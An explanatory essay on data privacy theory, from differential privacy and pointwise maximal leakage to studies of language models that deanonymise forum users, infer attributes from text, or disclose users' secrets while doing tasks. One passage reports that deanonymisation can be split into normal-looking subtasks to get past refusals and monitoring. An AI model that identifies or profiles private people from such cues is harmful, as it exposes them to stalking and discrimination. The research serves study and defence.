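Real populations fall somewhere between independence and clones. Ghosh and Kleinberg measure the influence of one person's data on another's by changing the first person's record, holding everyone else's fixed, and seeing how much the probabilities for the second person move. An influence of 0.1 means that they change by a factor of at most e^0.2, or about 1.22. Let t be the largest total influence that all the others have on any one person. If t is below 1, then

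ν ≤ 2ε / (1 − t)

A policy-maker who wants ν to be at most 0.2, so that odds change by no more than about 22%, can work out which ε to require. If t is 0.5, ε should be 0.05, and a noisy count will be off by 20 on average. If t is 0.9, ε should be 0.01, and the average error rises to 100.

The condition is stricter than it needs to be in some cases. Identical twins have unlimited influence on each other, so the formula does not apply to them, even though each loses only a factor of two in ε. The formula is also least helpful as t approaches 1, where a policy-maker would most like to rely on it, because ν can then become arbitrarily large compared with ε. Ghosh and Kleinberg show that a small change in correlation can sometimes have a very large effect. They compare this to a magnet, whose atoms tend to line up with their neighbours and, if that tendency is strong enough, can all respond together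 to a weak outside field. A small error in estimating how much people resemble each other could therefore make the guarantee much weaker than intended.

The problem can also arise with standard algorithms. For data with a strong form of positive correlation, the ordinary noisy count is provably as bad as any differentially private mechanism can be.

### Ada's form and Ada's genes

Some researchers have concluded from cases like these that differential privacy implicitly assumes independent records. Tschantz and colleagues reply that it needs no such assumption, and that the disagreement comes from confusing association with causation.

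In their example, Ada and her son Byron are thinking of joining a survey about a genetic disease. Ada's genes affect Byron's, so both survey records contain information about her. If a scientist could change Ada's genes before Byron's birth, both records would change, and the probability of a result could shift by a factor of e^(2ε). If the scientist changes only Ada's record, Byron's stays the same, and differential privacy limits the shift to a factor of e^ε, however closely their records resemble each other. An auditor can check this limit from the mechanism alone, without knowing who is related to whom.

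Tschantz and colleagues connect this with computer scientist Frank McSherry's distinction between secrets from you and secrets about you. The information Ada puts on her form comes from her, so she can refuse to provide it, but her genetic status is a secret about her, and Byron can reveal much of it without asking her.

Tschantz and colleagues note that both sides agree on the mathematics. The causal reading seems right about what the inequality means, but it does not make anyone on the ship safer. It also limits the port authority's responsibility to what Bob's own record added. Kifer and Machanavajjhala themselves, with their co-authors, reject before-and-after comparisons in the 2022 census paper, arguing that these would treat the discovery that smoking causes cancer as a privacy violation.

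A case that Tschantz and colleagues take from a study by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski shows most clearly how much this leaves exposed. Wang and Kosinski trained a neural network to predict people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. If they had trained it with differential privacy, each participant would have known that their own photograph made little difference to the network. (Developers can train language models under the same kind of guarantee, which then covers the finished weights.) Anyone could still run the network on a picture of somebody who never took part. Refusing to participate would not protect that person, who would have to persuade other people to refuse as well.

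### Releasing the population and hiding the dataset

Saeidian and colleagues think a before-and-after guarantee is still possible if it hides features peculiar to one dataset and allows the release of features of the population. They use min-entropy to distinguish the two. Someone who knows the true distribution of the data can predict a population feature without seeing the release, but cannot predict a feature peculiar to the dataset.

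Suppose that each of 40,000 patients independently has a 10% chance of a disease. The number of cases will be close to 4,000, with a standard deviation of 60. Anyone who knew the 10% rate could predict that the number, rounded to the nearest thousand, would almost certainly be 4,000. They could not reliably predict the exact number, such as 4,037, because no single value has more than about a 0.7% chance, so the exact number is a fact about these particular patients.

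Their measure is pointwise maximal leakage. For a secret database X and an output y, it is

ℓ(X → y) = ln of the largest value, over all databases x, of Pr[X = x | y] / Pr[X = x]

In other words, the measure is the logarithm of the largest factor by which publishing y raises the probability of any possible database. It also limits how much y can improve the chance of guessing any feature of the data, including features defined using outside facts. It covers everything a reader can infer from y, whether or not one person's record made the inference possible. Saeidian and colleagues use natural logarithms, so one bit of min-entropy is about 0.69 on their scale.

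If no output has leakage above ε, the chance of guessing a feature correctly can grow by a factor of at most e^ε. Suppose a diagnosis is equally likely to be any of sixteen. A reader who knows the true distribution has a 1/16 chance of guessing it before seeing the output and, with ε = 1, at most a 17% chance afterwards. A reader cannot become certain of any feature whose min-entropy is greater than ε, because the chance of guessing it starts below e^(−ε) and therefore stays below 1 even after growing by a factor of e^ε.

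Saeidian and colleagues extend this last result to readers with wrong beliefs about the data, as long as those readers have not ruled out any possible database. An output can make such a reader certain only by ruling out every alternative, and which databases it rules out does not depend on how likely the reader thought each one was.

The proposal avoids a clash with Dwork and Naor's theorem by narrowing what counts as useful. For Saeidian and colleagues, a release is useful if it teaches people about the population, so someone who already knows the distribution gains nothing from it. Answers that predictable work poorly as the pad that hides a secret in Dwork and Naor's proof. Saeidian and colleagues excuse the disclosure of Terry Gross's height, and by the same reasoning they hold that an insurer does not invade Bob's privacy when it raises his premium because published figures link smoking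 to lung disease.

This is a serious loss for some users. A hospital manager checking whether this winter brought 40 more cases than last winter needs a fact about one dataset, and so does an official who allocates parliamentary seats by the actual number of residents. Other users get more accurate answers. Suppose each person in a database independently has the same chance, between 40% and 60%, of having some trait. A noisy count with a differential privacy parameter of 0.1 then leaks at most about 0.059 about each person by this measure, so the keeper could add less noise and stay within a limit of 0.1 by the same measure.

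### How much certainty counts as disclosure

The weakest part of the proposal is its definition of disclosure, under which a release discloses something only if a reader becomes completely certain. Laplace noise makes every output possible for every database, so a reader who began without ruling anything out never becomes completely certain. Rounding the count at ε = 10 recovers the true value 99.3% of the time, yet by this definition the count would disclose nothing. Saeidian and colleagues acknowledge that other definitions could lead to different conclusions and might require limits on what adversaries know. A rule based on their work should set a low ceiling on leakage, not just prohibit disclosure.

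The guarantee also depends on readers having ruled nothing out, and outside knowledge often rules things out. Suppose a patient has one of four equally likely diagnoses, A to D, and a hospital reveals only whether its number of patients is odd or even. If odd and even are equally likely, the leakage is 0.69, well below the diagnosis's min-entropy of 1.39. But someone may have heard from a clerk that the diagnosis is A if the number is even and C if it is odd. That person learns the diagnosis as soon as the hospital publishes. Saeidian and colleagues define a conditional form of leakage for people who already have such information, but their main theorem does not limit it. Dwork and Naor's auxiliary string is this kind of information, so the new guarantee does little to restrict their adversary when a release contains enough unpredictable information.

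A keeper also rarely knows the true distribution. Saeidian and colleagues suggest requiring the bound to hold for every distribution in a set of plausible ones, which again raises the question of who chooses the set.

Later papers have mostly built on the measure. *A Tight Context-aware Privacy Bound for Histogram Publication* (2025) applies it to published tables, and *Context-aware Privacy Bounds for Linear Queries* (2026) applies it to database queries. *Contraction and Statistical Inference under Privacy for Uniformly Bounded Distributions* (2026) treats it as a generalisation of local differential privacy, in which people add noise to their own data before sharing it.

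One of the follow-ups found that an answer can be harmless nearly every time but revealing on rare occasions, which affects how a rule should be worded. A keeper asked whether a group of 100 people includes more than ten women can almost always reply "yes" and reveal practically nothing. But a "no" would be so surprising that its leakage would exceed any sensible limit. *Privacy Mechanism Design based on Empirical Distributions* (2025) describes a weaker guarantee for such cases, which allows leakage to exceed the limit with a small probability.

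*Information Leakage Envelopes* (2026) shows that this weaker guarantee can disappear when somebody relabels the outputs. In its example, the original outputs keep the leakage factor within 10/9 at least 90% of the time. Relabelling produces two equally likely outputs, each with a factor of 6/5, so both exceed the limit. Processing an output cannot weaken strict differential privacy or the strict form of the leakage limit.

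| The demand | Does Dwork and Naor's theorem rule it out? | What it protects | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody learns anything new about P from the release | Yes, if the release is useful and unpredictable enough | Every fact about P | Nothing, but only a nearly useless release can meet it |
| The release is almost equally likely with or without P's record, within a stated ε | No | Whatever P's own record would have added | Facts about P that follow from general patterns or from relatives' records |
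| The release barely changes anyone's odds about P, provided the data fit a stated list of distributions | No, because the list limits what readers may already know | P's secrets, even where other people's records bear on them | P, if the real data or a reader's knowledge falls outside the list |
| The release barely changes anyone's odds about P, whatever the data are like | Yes, under the same conditions as the first demand; the no-free-lunch theorem also rules it out | P's secrets in every possible population | Nothing, but the release cannot distinguish a healthy city from a sick one |
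| No output has pointwise maximal leakage above a stated ε | No, because it treats only predictable facts about the population as useful | Features peculiar to this dataset | Population facts and what they imply about P; secrets that a reader's outside knowledge has already narrowed down |

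## Testing the theorem's assumptions against a deployed model

Dwork and Naor considered a record keeper who releases facts about groups to readers the keeper cannot tell apart. A company that runs a chatbot differs from that keeper in several ways, some of which help it withhold information and others of which make that harder.

| What Dwork and Naor assume or intend | Does it hold for a deployed model? | Effect on a withholding requirement |
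|---|---|---|
| People cannot predict the useful answers | Yes | An absolute guarantee stays out of reach |
| The release is safe in the hands of readers with no auxiliary information | Not if the model repeats training records | Harder to meet, but the theorem does not excuse the failure |
| Users and adversaries get the same answers | Partly | Easier to meet |
| Useful answers are facts about groups | Often not | Harder to meet |
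| Auxiliary information comes from outside the mechanism | No | Harder to meet, though the developer can restrict searches |

### Answers that people cannot predict

The proof requires useful answers with enough min-entropy, which was 100 bits for a 20-bit secret. A chatbot's answers easily meet this requirement. People consult it because they don't know what it will answer, and the answers to a hundred independent yes-or-no questions are enough if an outsider would guess each one correctly only half the time.

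Refusals and varied wording don't help the developer much. The clerk who builds the pad can pick questions that the model does answer and use only the content of each answer (a yes, a year, a name). If a few answers still change between conversations, a fuzzy extractor corrects them, but the clerk has to ask more questions.

The theorem also assumes that the answers are hard to get elsewhere, as the Lithuanian averages are. Much of what a chatbot says comes from public pages that people could find themselves with enough time, so the assumption holds most clearly for an assistant that reads private material, such as Hanne Brock's calendar or a hospital's records.

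So the core of the argument still applies, and no useful model can offer Dalenius's guarantee. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues reach a related result for model answers in general, that any defence limiting what a user can infer from them also reduces their usefulness.

However, an assistant can sometimes protect a secret with very little loss of usefulness. *InferPriv* counts a leak only where the assistant could have completed its task without acting on the secret. In one example, an assistant booking a hotel for a user with diabetes asks for a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast, when it could have asked whether the rooms have refrigerators. When GPT-6.1-Sol had general instructions, the recipient could use its replies to identify the secret within three guesses in 40.8% of cases. Adding an instruction not to overshare cut this to 25.2%,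 while the share of replies that met all the task's requirements fell only from 95.1% to 94.8%. (A case counts as a leak if any one of five replies gives the secret away, so the rate for a single reply is lower.) The theorem doesn't excuse the remaining 25.2%, because none of those tasks required the assistant to hint at the secret.

### A release that is safe by itself

Dwork and Naor assume that almost nobody can learn a secret from the release alone. A model that repeats training records breaks this assumption. When Pythia-6.9b completed a passage with somebody's phone number, the reader did not have to combine the output with another fact, such as the comparison to the average Lithuanian woman's height in Dwork and Naor's example. The experimenters did have to supply the preceding text, which is a kind of auxiliary information, though it can be as ordinary as a name followed by the word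 "phone".

The effect appears in the formula for the gap, Δ = 1 − (γ + μ + error + 2^−ℓ), where μ is an upper bound on the probability that someone with only the release can produce a breach. Suppose a model gives a patient's phone number to 60% of the strangers who ask. Then μ is at least 0.6, and with γ at 0.01 the gap guaranteed by the theorem is at most 0.39, compared with 0.989 in the earlier example. The guarantee is weaker because the model already gives the secret to most strangers who ask, so an auxiliary string can add less.

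A developer cannot cite the theorem in defence of a model that recites records, because the proof assumes that the keeper of the data has already dealt with such leaks. Preventing them is harder for a developer than for a health ministry, since officials can check a table before they publish it, but nobody can read every answer a model might give. Prevention may be expensive, but the theorem gives no reason to think it impossible.

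### Different answers for different people

Unlike a published table, a chatbot can base its answer on the wording of a request, the purpose the user gives, and the account the user has logged in with. It can therefore withhold information from a patient's stalker that it would give to her doctor.

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, measured how much the request matters when the data stay the same. They gave models two tables of ten people each. One table was anonymous, and exactly one person appeared in both. When asked an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more, GPT-5 picked out the shared person in 8 of 60 cases. When asked to find anyone who appeared in both tables, it did so in 51 of 60.

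A printed table could not produce such a large difference. But a harmless request did not reliably keep the model from identifying someone. Claude 4.5 picked out the shared person in 46 of 60 cases when the user asked only the business question, and in 55 of 60 when the user asked for a match.

Ko and colleagues then added a privacy instruction, which brought the rate to 7% or less for both models under every kind of request. When the user named a target, the instruction also lowered GPT-5's score for completing the task from 0.87 to 0.82, and Claude 4.5's from 0.99 to 0.45. Developers have since replaced both models, but the difference is a reason not to assume that one wording will suit every system.

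People can also easily lie about their purpose. A man who wants Brock's home address can say that he has found her dog, and the model cannot check. An account is more reliable evidence. If a hospital gives each member of staff a login, it has verified who they are, and the login works rather like the decryption key that a statistical table lacks. But the login doesn't show whether a nurse is conscientious or nosy. Anyone can also run an open-weight model without a login, because its developer publishes the weights.

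Even with these gaps, a requirement is easier to meet when a system can give different people different answers. Brock's assistant can give her address to her practice manager and refuse it to the man with the dog, whereas a ministry must decide what to tell everybody.

### Useful facts about one person

A statistical database is meant to release only facts about groups, but the proof does not require this, because the utility vector can hold the answer to any question about the records. The theorem therefore still holds if users want facts about individuals, though the remedy that Dwork and Naor recommend works much less well in that case.

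Differential privacy suits a ministry because the diabetes table doesn't need to depend noticeably on any one patient, but a chatbot's answer about a mayor does need to depend on the mayor. Suppose a user asks what year the mayor of a small town took office, and a model with no data about this mayor would guess correctly 5% of the time. If the model is differentially private at ε = 0.1 for everything written about the mayor, its chance of answering correctly is at most 5% × 1.105, or about 5.5%. The guarantee therefore prevents the model from reliably answering a question that any voter is entitled to ask. The alternative from Saeidian and colleagues does not help either, since it defines a release's usefulness only by what people can learn from it about the population.

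Sometimes the user's whole purpose is to identify someone. Ko and colleagues tested a request from a shop investigating fraud, which wanted to know whether its anonymous reviewers had bought anything. A rule that forbids models from linking records to people would block this check. A rule with an exception for fraud would need criteria for who may claim it, and the man with the dog will also claim to meet them.

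A statistical office can adopt a simple policy of publishing only facts about groups. A rule for a chatbot has to distinguish facts about a person that the chatbot can disclose, such as a surgeon's publications, from facts about her that it must withhold, such as her dialysis. This makes the rule harder to write and to meet.

### Outside knowledge inside the system

In the height example, the reader already has the remark about Terry Gross, and the ministry has no control over it. A language model itself contains a great deal of such information.

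*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), an early study that measured this, gives the example of a commenter who complains about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn". GPT-4 concluded that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make hook turns. The person asking GPT-4 could have known nothing about Australian traffic.

Staab and colleagues took 520 public Reddit profiles, with 5,814 comments, and spent about 112 hours labelling them by hand for eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. They then had nine models guess these attributes from the comments. GPT-4 did best. Its first guess was correct 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses was correct 95.2% of the time. It took a 240th of the time human labellers needed, at roughly a hundredth of the cost. After a commercial tool had removed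 every place name it could detect, GPT-4 still guessed location correctly about 55% of the time, down from 86%.

"Correct" here means that the model agreed with a careful human reader, because nobody checked the answers with the people behind the profiles. If the same clue misled both the readers and GPT-4, their shared wrong answer counted as correct. The human labellers had advantages over GPT-4, such as a search engine and the names of the forums, so the result is still impressive for a model more than three years old.

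*On the Privacy of LLMs* compares newer and older open models and finds that those trained on more text generally infer attributes more accurately. The Qwen3 models, trained on 36 trillion tokens, do better than the Llama-2 models, trained on 2 trillion. The two families differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that the amount of text is the cause. Size alone doesn't reliably predict accuracy, since one of the deeper models did worse than several shallower ones.

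### Matching anonymous accounts to people

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can identify a specific person, which takes more than guessing that she is a woman in Melbourne.

Such a test needs accounts whose owners the experimenters already know. Lermen and colleagues found 987 people who had linked to their own LinkedIn profile from Hacker News, a forum for programmers. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from these people's forum accounts and mixed them with other accounts, for a total of about 89,000. For each LinkedIn profile, the system had to pick the matching forum account or abstain.

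Precision is the share of the system's guesses that are right, and recall is the share of all the people that it correctly matches. Guessing only when a match looks likely raises precision but lowers recall. With the threshold set for 90% precision, the system correctly matched between 54% and 55% of people. An older method, which Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov devised to match anonymous Netflix ratings to named reviewers, correctly matched 0.1% at the same precision.

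The paper's headline result, a recall of up to 68% at 90% precision, corresponds to a run with only 1,000 candidate accounts, where the system matched 68.3%. At 99% precision, recall was 45.1% in the main experiment but 33.0% in a separate analysis with the same 89,000 candidates, so the figures at this precision are less certain than the others.

In another test, Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' histories in two, discarded a year in the middle, and asked the system to pair the halves. It paired 67.3% at 90% precision, compared with 0.4% for the older method. When the system had only people's opinions of films, it matched just 8.5% of users across film forums, but 48.1% of those who had discussed ten or more of the same films in both places.

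The older method, which scored near zero, was not designed for ordinary prose. It compares structured lists, so Lermen and colleagues had to reduce each forum account to a list of attributes, such as employers and programming languages, before applying it. It works well on the kind of data it was built for. Ko and colleagues repeated the Netflix experiment with 1,000 users and slightly falsified ratings and dates. Given eight of a user's films, the older method, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 each identified the user at least 97% of the time. Given two films, the older method identified 56% to 60% of users, GPT-5 identified 79%, and Claude 4.5 identified 53%. The big change is that free text no longer protects its writers by being too messy to match automatically.

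Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their recall figures may be too high for the real world. People who link their forum account to their CV probably reveal more about themselves than people trying to stay anonymous. Many anonymous writers also have no matching profile among the candidates, so any guess about them is wrong. In a simulation of this second problem using the split Reddit histories, the system could still find about 9% of the matches at 90% precision when only one account in 10,000 had a match.

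Dalenius's aim, read literally, does not count matching these accounts as disclosure, because a determined investigator could have matched them from public pages without the model. But the model greatly reduces the effort involved. In a further experiment, an agent (a model that can carry out searches on its own) identified 226 of 338 Hacker News users for one to four dollars each, work that Lermen and colleagues say could take a human investigator hours. A withholding requirement meant to cover such matches has to mention effort explicitly, because neither Dalenius's wording nor the theorem accounts for it.

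### What the model holds and what it looks up

The matching experiments gave the system both sets of data it had to match. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) separates what a model already holds in its weights from what it finds by searching. Wen and Li took 822 people who had answered questions about themselves on Reddit under their own names, and had a model write a fictional interview with each. The interviews omitted names and were based on facts from web pages the person had linked to. Judges who read a mixture of these and real interviews could not tell them apart.

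Without a search tool, three open-weight models (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash) named the right person for 15% to 28% of the interviews. With search, the five best configurations reached 47% to 48%. When a person's name appeared in the search results, the models identified that person 91.2% of the time, so most of the difficulty lay in finding the right page. Wen and Li estimate that, for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, a defence aimed only at search would fail to prevent about half of the successful identifications.

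The weights hold more information about people who appear often on the public internet. OpenAI warned in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that people could combine GPT-4 with outside data to try to identify individuals. Staufer notes that models tend to lump together people who rarely appear online, which makes unique details about them hard to recover, and that a model with too little information may invent details.

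Search fills part of that gap. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that, given a person's name and affiliation, assembles a profile from public sources in ten minutes for less than three dollars. More than 90% of the facts were accurate. Each fact may have been harmless on the page where it first appeared, but the agent combines them, a step Dwork and Naor left to their adversary.

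The company that runs a model may also have auxiliary information. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) considers users who send their prompts through a go-between that hides their names. The provider still sees the text and can compare it with other conversations. At a setting that accepts 10% of false matches, an attacker could re-identify at least one conversation for 50% to 75% of the users in a collection of programming chats, but for about 10% of the users in a collection of general chats.

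Success rates are also much lower for ordinary material. Wen and Li examined all 1,250 real interviews in Anthropic's published anonymised set and could verify a match for 43, or 3.4%. Ko and colleagues gave an agent 30 ChatGPT conversations selected for their private content, and it identified one person. Real interviews have no answer key, so some correct matches may have gone unverified. Even so, the 48% figure describes people who had put a lot about themselves online, and a regulator should not apply it to the general public.

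A developer can instruct a model not to identify people. Wen and Li tested such an instruction on 143 interviews that at least one model had previously solved, and average accuracy fell from 75.1% to 21.6%. GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest reasoning setting fell from 95.1% to zero, but Gemini 3.7 Flash fell only from 97.2% to 50.3%, and Llama 4 Maverick was slightly more accurate with the instruction than without it.

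In 58% of the replies that withheld the person's name, the model still described their job, institution or other distinguishing details. One reply described a research fellow in biochemical engineering, with two named institutions and an unusual type of lectureship. A reader could paste those details into a search engine to look for the person. In 37% of the replies without a name, the model had come across the name while searching. This would not necessarily breach a rule about what users learn, if users cannot see the search record, but it would matter under a rule about what the company collects.

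In *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, a blog post about the matching study, Lermen doubts that refusals and monitoring can do much more. Deanonymization can be split into tasks such as summarising and ranking, which look like normal use, and users of open-weight models can remove the safeguards.

A requirement about inferences is therefore harder for a developer to meet than for a ministry, which could at least say that the reader had supplied the missing fact. But a company that runs its own search tool can see every query the model sends and can block a search for a private person's home address before any results come back, whereas the ministry could not know what its readers had heard about Terry Gross.

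## Telling a leaked record from an inference

A man tells a chatbot that his colleague, P, is 35, tires easily and recently had blurred vision in one eye, and asks what might be wrong. The chatbot answers that P has multiple sclerosis. It may have learned this from a post in which P announced the diagnosis, or inferred it from the symptoms.

One way to tell a leaked record from an inference is to ask whether the system would have produced the same statement about P if the developer had left out P's data.

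### Running the test

The developer asks the model the man's question many times and counts how often it names multiple sclerosis, then repeats this with a second model trained on everything except P's data. If both models name the disease 30% of the time, the answer is an inference, and the model would treat any 35-year-old with those symptoms the same way. If the first model names it 95% of the time and the second 30%, general knowledge accounts for 30 percentage points and P's data for the other 65, so the answer is mostly a leak.

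A fall in the rate is also a leak. If the model trained with P's data named the disease only 2% of the time, it would be leaking that P probably doesn't have it.

Training involves random choices, so two models can differ even when they are trained on the same data. The developer needs to train several models with P's data and several without it. If five models with the data give 93%, 96%, 95%, 97% and 94%, and five without it give 28%, 35%, 25%, 31% and 31%, the gap is clearly not due to chance. A gap as small as the one between 33% and 30% could easily be due to chance.

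Differential privacy with a small ε guarantees in advance that this gap will be small for everyone. A jump from 30% to 95% requires an ε of at least 2.6, because the chance of any other answer falls from 70% to 5%, a factor of 14, and ln 14 ≈ 2.6.

Kifer and colleagues base their definition of a breach on the same comparison. They say an unwanted inference violates someone's privacy only if including that person's information caused it. Their example is the first Cancer Prevention Study, which followed a large group of volunteers until 1972 and linked smoking to cancer. A chain-smoking millennial was born after the study ended, so we know without repeating it that her data played no part in what it implies about her.

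### Predicting voters' ethnicity from census tables

In April 2021 the US Census Bureau released demonstration data showing how its new, differentially private system would have changed the 2010 results. In *The use of differential privacy for census data*, Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) used these data to predict the race or ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina. They could check the predictions because the state's voter file includes self-reported race and ethnicity.

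Their method combines a voter's surname with the racial make-up of her census block. If one in 100 Black Americans and one in 1,000 white Americans have her surname, and her block is 20% Black and 80% white, the odds that she is Black are 0.20 × 0.01 to 0.80 × 0.001, or 5 to 2, a probability of 71%. If the Bureau's noise changed the 20% to 22%, the probability would be 74%, and the method would classify her the same way.

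Using first, middle and last names, the method misclassified 10.0% of voters with the published 2010 tables. With the new system, it misclassified 9.9% at ε = 12.2 and 10.3% at ε = 4.5. Labelling every voter white would have misclassified about 30%. An early version of the paper concluded that the protected data "may not provide universal privacy protection".

Ten researchers, including Dwork and Naor, disagreed in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2021). They used a similar example, a 40-year-old smoker called Mr S, and argued that if concluding he has an elevated risk of cancer violated his privacy, then science itself would be a privacy attack. In the census case, the prediction is based on a name and address instead of a smoking habit. If the voter with the unusual surname moved to a block that is 2% Black, her predicted chance of being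 Black would be only 17%, although nothing else about her had changed. "It is not a privacy compromise, it is science," they wrote. They considered the equal accuracy a success for the new system, which had hidden individual answers and kept the general pattern.

Kenny and colleagues still had a serious point, because an outsider could correctly predict race, the most sensitive item in the tables, for nine voters in ten. They also questioned whether differential privacy suits a census. The method compares the results with and without one person's answers, but census takers try to count everyone, whether or not they volunteer.

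Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who supports the Bureau's new system, raised a further difficulty in a blog post. The Bureau had justified the change by showing that an attacker could reconstruct individual records from the 2010 tables. The attacker could correctly recover race and other details for 17% of people, or 58% with accurate names and addresses. Hullman accepted that reconstruction is a different kind of attack from prediction. Reconstruction depends on individual answers. For example, if a block has two residents, and the tables give their average age as 40 and the older one's age as 50, the younger must be 30. But she thought it was a lot to ask the public to be alarmed by the 17% and unconcerned that someone could predict race for far more people.

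Kenny and colleagues changed their wording in response. The revised working paper, *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting*, reports in its abstract only that the system does not make predictions of race less accurate overall. The article they published that October grants that the system may satisfy differential privacy. It adds that the system may do no more to prevent accurate prediction of sensitive attributes than the Bureau's 2010 method did. (An abstract on co-author Kosuke Imai's website has the stronger claim that the system "does not universally protect respondent privacy".)

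Bun and colleagues seem right about what the result showed, but the evidence for it is indirect. Kenny and colleagues compared tables with different amounts of noise, not tables with and without a given voter. Hullman could not tell whether they had tried to exclude the 2010 records of the voters they tested. Many of those voters had presumably answered the 2010 census, so their own answers were in the block totals. One answer changes a percentage by half a point in a block of 200 people, but if a block has only one resident, an exact table would show that resident's race. That would be a leak even though the method of prediction is the same. The 2010 tables were not fully exact, because the Bureau had swapped some entries to protect people with unusual answers. Still, the heavier noise raised the error rate by only 0.3 points, which suggests that few of the predictions depended on the voter's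 own answers.

### Inferring genes from a drug dose

An earlier dispute, about a medical model, comes with figures for people inside and outside the training data.

Warfarin reduces blood clotting. Too little can lead to a stroke and too much to uncontrolled bleeding, and the right dose can differ tenfold between patients, partly because of variants in two genes. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (2014), Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues studied a model that predicts the dose from a patient's genes and details such as age, height and weight. They used the model in reverse, to infer a patient's genes from her dose and background. An attacker tries each genetic variant in the model and picks the one that best fits the known dose, allowing for how common each variant is. If the model predicts 40 milligrams a week for one variant, 30 for another and 20 for a third, a patient who takes 21 probably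 has the third.

For a gene called VKORC1, always guessing the most common combination of variants would be right 36% of the time. Fredrikson and colleagues' attack was right about 58% of the time for the 2,644 patients whose records had trained the model, and about three percentage points less often for 853 patients whose records had not. So the model improved on the simple guess by roughly 22 points for patients in the training data and 19 for the others. The 19 points are inference, and the other three are a leak. The leak was small but real, since the difference persisted on average when the researchers divided the patients in 100 other ways.

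The three-point gap is an average, so it could come from a slight leak about every patient or from the complete exposure of about one patient in fifteen. A rule that limits only the average gap would treat both cases the same.

The computer scientist Frank McSherry objected to attacks of this kind in a 2016 blog post, which OpenDP's *cs208 annotated bibliography* lists as a response to inference attacks on machine learning. Shokri and colleagues (2016) explain the objection in *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*. A model that works on new patients has found correlations that hold for the whole population, so its creator cannot prevent inferences from them by choosing a different training sample or training method. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) gives the example of a study that links a visible trait to a genetic predisposition to a disease.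 Anyone who sees the trait can then infer something about the person's genome.

This is a good response to 19 of the 22 points, but it doesn't address the other three. Fredrikson and colleagues reported the difference between the two groups of patients, though their headline figure was the 22 points. They also wrote that where privacy and usefulness conflict, strict control over who can use the model may be best. That remedy does not depend on how the total is divided.

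They also tested differential privacy. With ε at 1, the attack on VKORC1 did no better on training patients than on others, as expected. More surprisingly, it beat guessing by only five points, so it had also lost most of its ability to infer the gene for any patient. Noise large enough to hide one patient among 2,644 probably also obscured much of the link between genes and dose. In simulated clinical trials, models with an ε of 5 or less raised the risk of death and other bad outcomes to as much as 1.26 times that under ordinary fixed dosing. "We couldn't strike a balance," Fredrikson says in the Wisconsin Institute for Discovery's *Researchers Search for New Ways to Balance Big Data and Privacy*.

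### Filling in a blank without the model

Statisticians often fill in a blank on a form using the answers of similar people, which they call imputation. An attacker can do the same with general statistics, without using the model. In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, Jayaraman and Evans (2022) asked whether attacks on models reveal anything more than imputation does.

The experiment used small neural networks trained on 50,000 Texas hospital records to predict which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had undergone. The attacker had 10,000 of these records with the patient's ethnicity missing, and had to pick the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic. About 28% of all patients were Hispanic, so about 28 of 100 random picks would be right. The attacker also had some complete records of other patients to learn from. The table shows the average number of correct picks. The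 last two columns combine imputation with what the attacker can get from the model.

| Complete records the attacker has | Imputation alone | With the model's answers | With the model's weights and neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |

With 5,000 records, the attacker gains nothing reliable from the model, because the differences in that row are within the margin of error. Earlier published attacks had assumed an attacker about this well informed. Jayaraman and Evans found that those attacks did no better than imputation, and that several did worse than always guessing the most common value. With 50 records, imputation is no better than picking at random, but an attacker who can inspect the model's neurons is right half the time.

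To see whether this gain came from the patients' own records, Jayaraman and Evans did something close to the with-and-without test. On average, they found 38.6 Hispanic patients whom imputation had marked as unlikely to be Hispanic but whom the attack identified from the model's neurons. The attack also wrongly identified about 37 other patients. They deleted the records of the Hispanic patients it had found, retrained the model and attacked again. On average, 23.4 of those patients were still exposed, so the attack worked without the record for about 60% of them.

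The other 15.2 were not necessarily all leaks, because another 10.8 patients became exposed even though nobody had deleted or added their records. Retraining evidently moves some people in and out of the exposed group by itself, so a single retrained model is not enough to settle an individual case.

Differentially private training at ε = 1 did not noticeably reduce the attack's success on the hospital data, although it cut the model's accuracy on new patients from 46% to 30%. This is consistent with the attack relying mainly on general patterns, which differential privacy does not hide.

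Jayaraman and Evans do not conclude that such attacks are harmless. They cite Graham Cormode's view that a model creates a privacy risk if it allows a more accurate guess about someone, whether or not that person was in the training data. Their attacker with 50 records is like the reader who has never seen the average height of Lithuanian women, and the model supplies the missing statistics. The with-and-without test misses this because it compares two models with each other and not with what people could guess without a model. It is therefore better to judge a model by all three figures, which for the VKORC1 gene are 36% by simple guessing, about 55% with a model that had not seen the patient's record, and about 58% with one that had.

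### What attribute inference means for language models

Language model researchers use "attribute inference" differently. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) defines it as prompting a ready-made model to work out a user's age, location or other attributes from the user's own text. The definition does not specify whether that text was in the training data. The Reddit study by Staab and colleagues fits this description. If GPT-4 had trained on some of those comments, or on others by the same people, some of its correct guesses may have been leaks, and an accuracy figure cannot show how many. For the commenter who complained about a hook turn, an inference is much more likely than a leak, since general knowledge of Melbourne is enough to guess the location.

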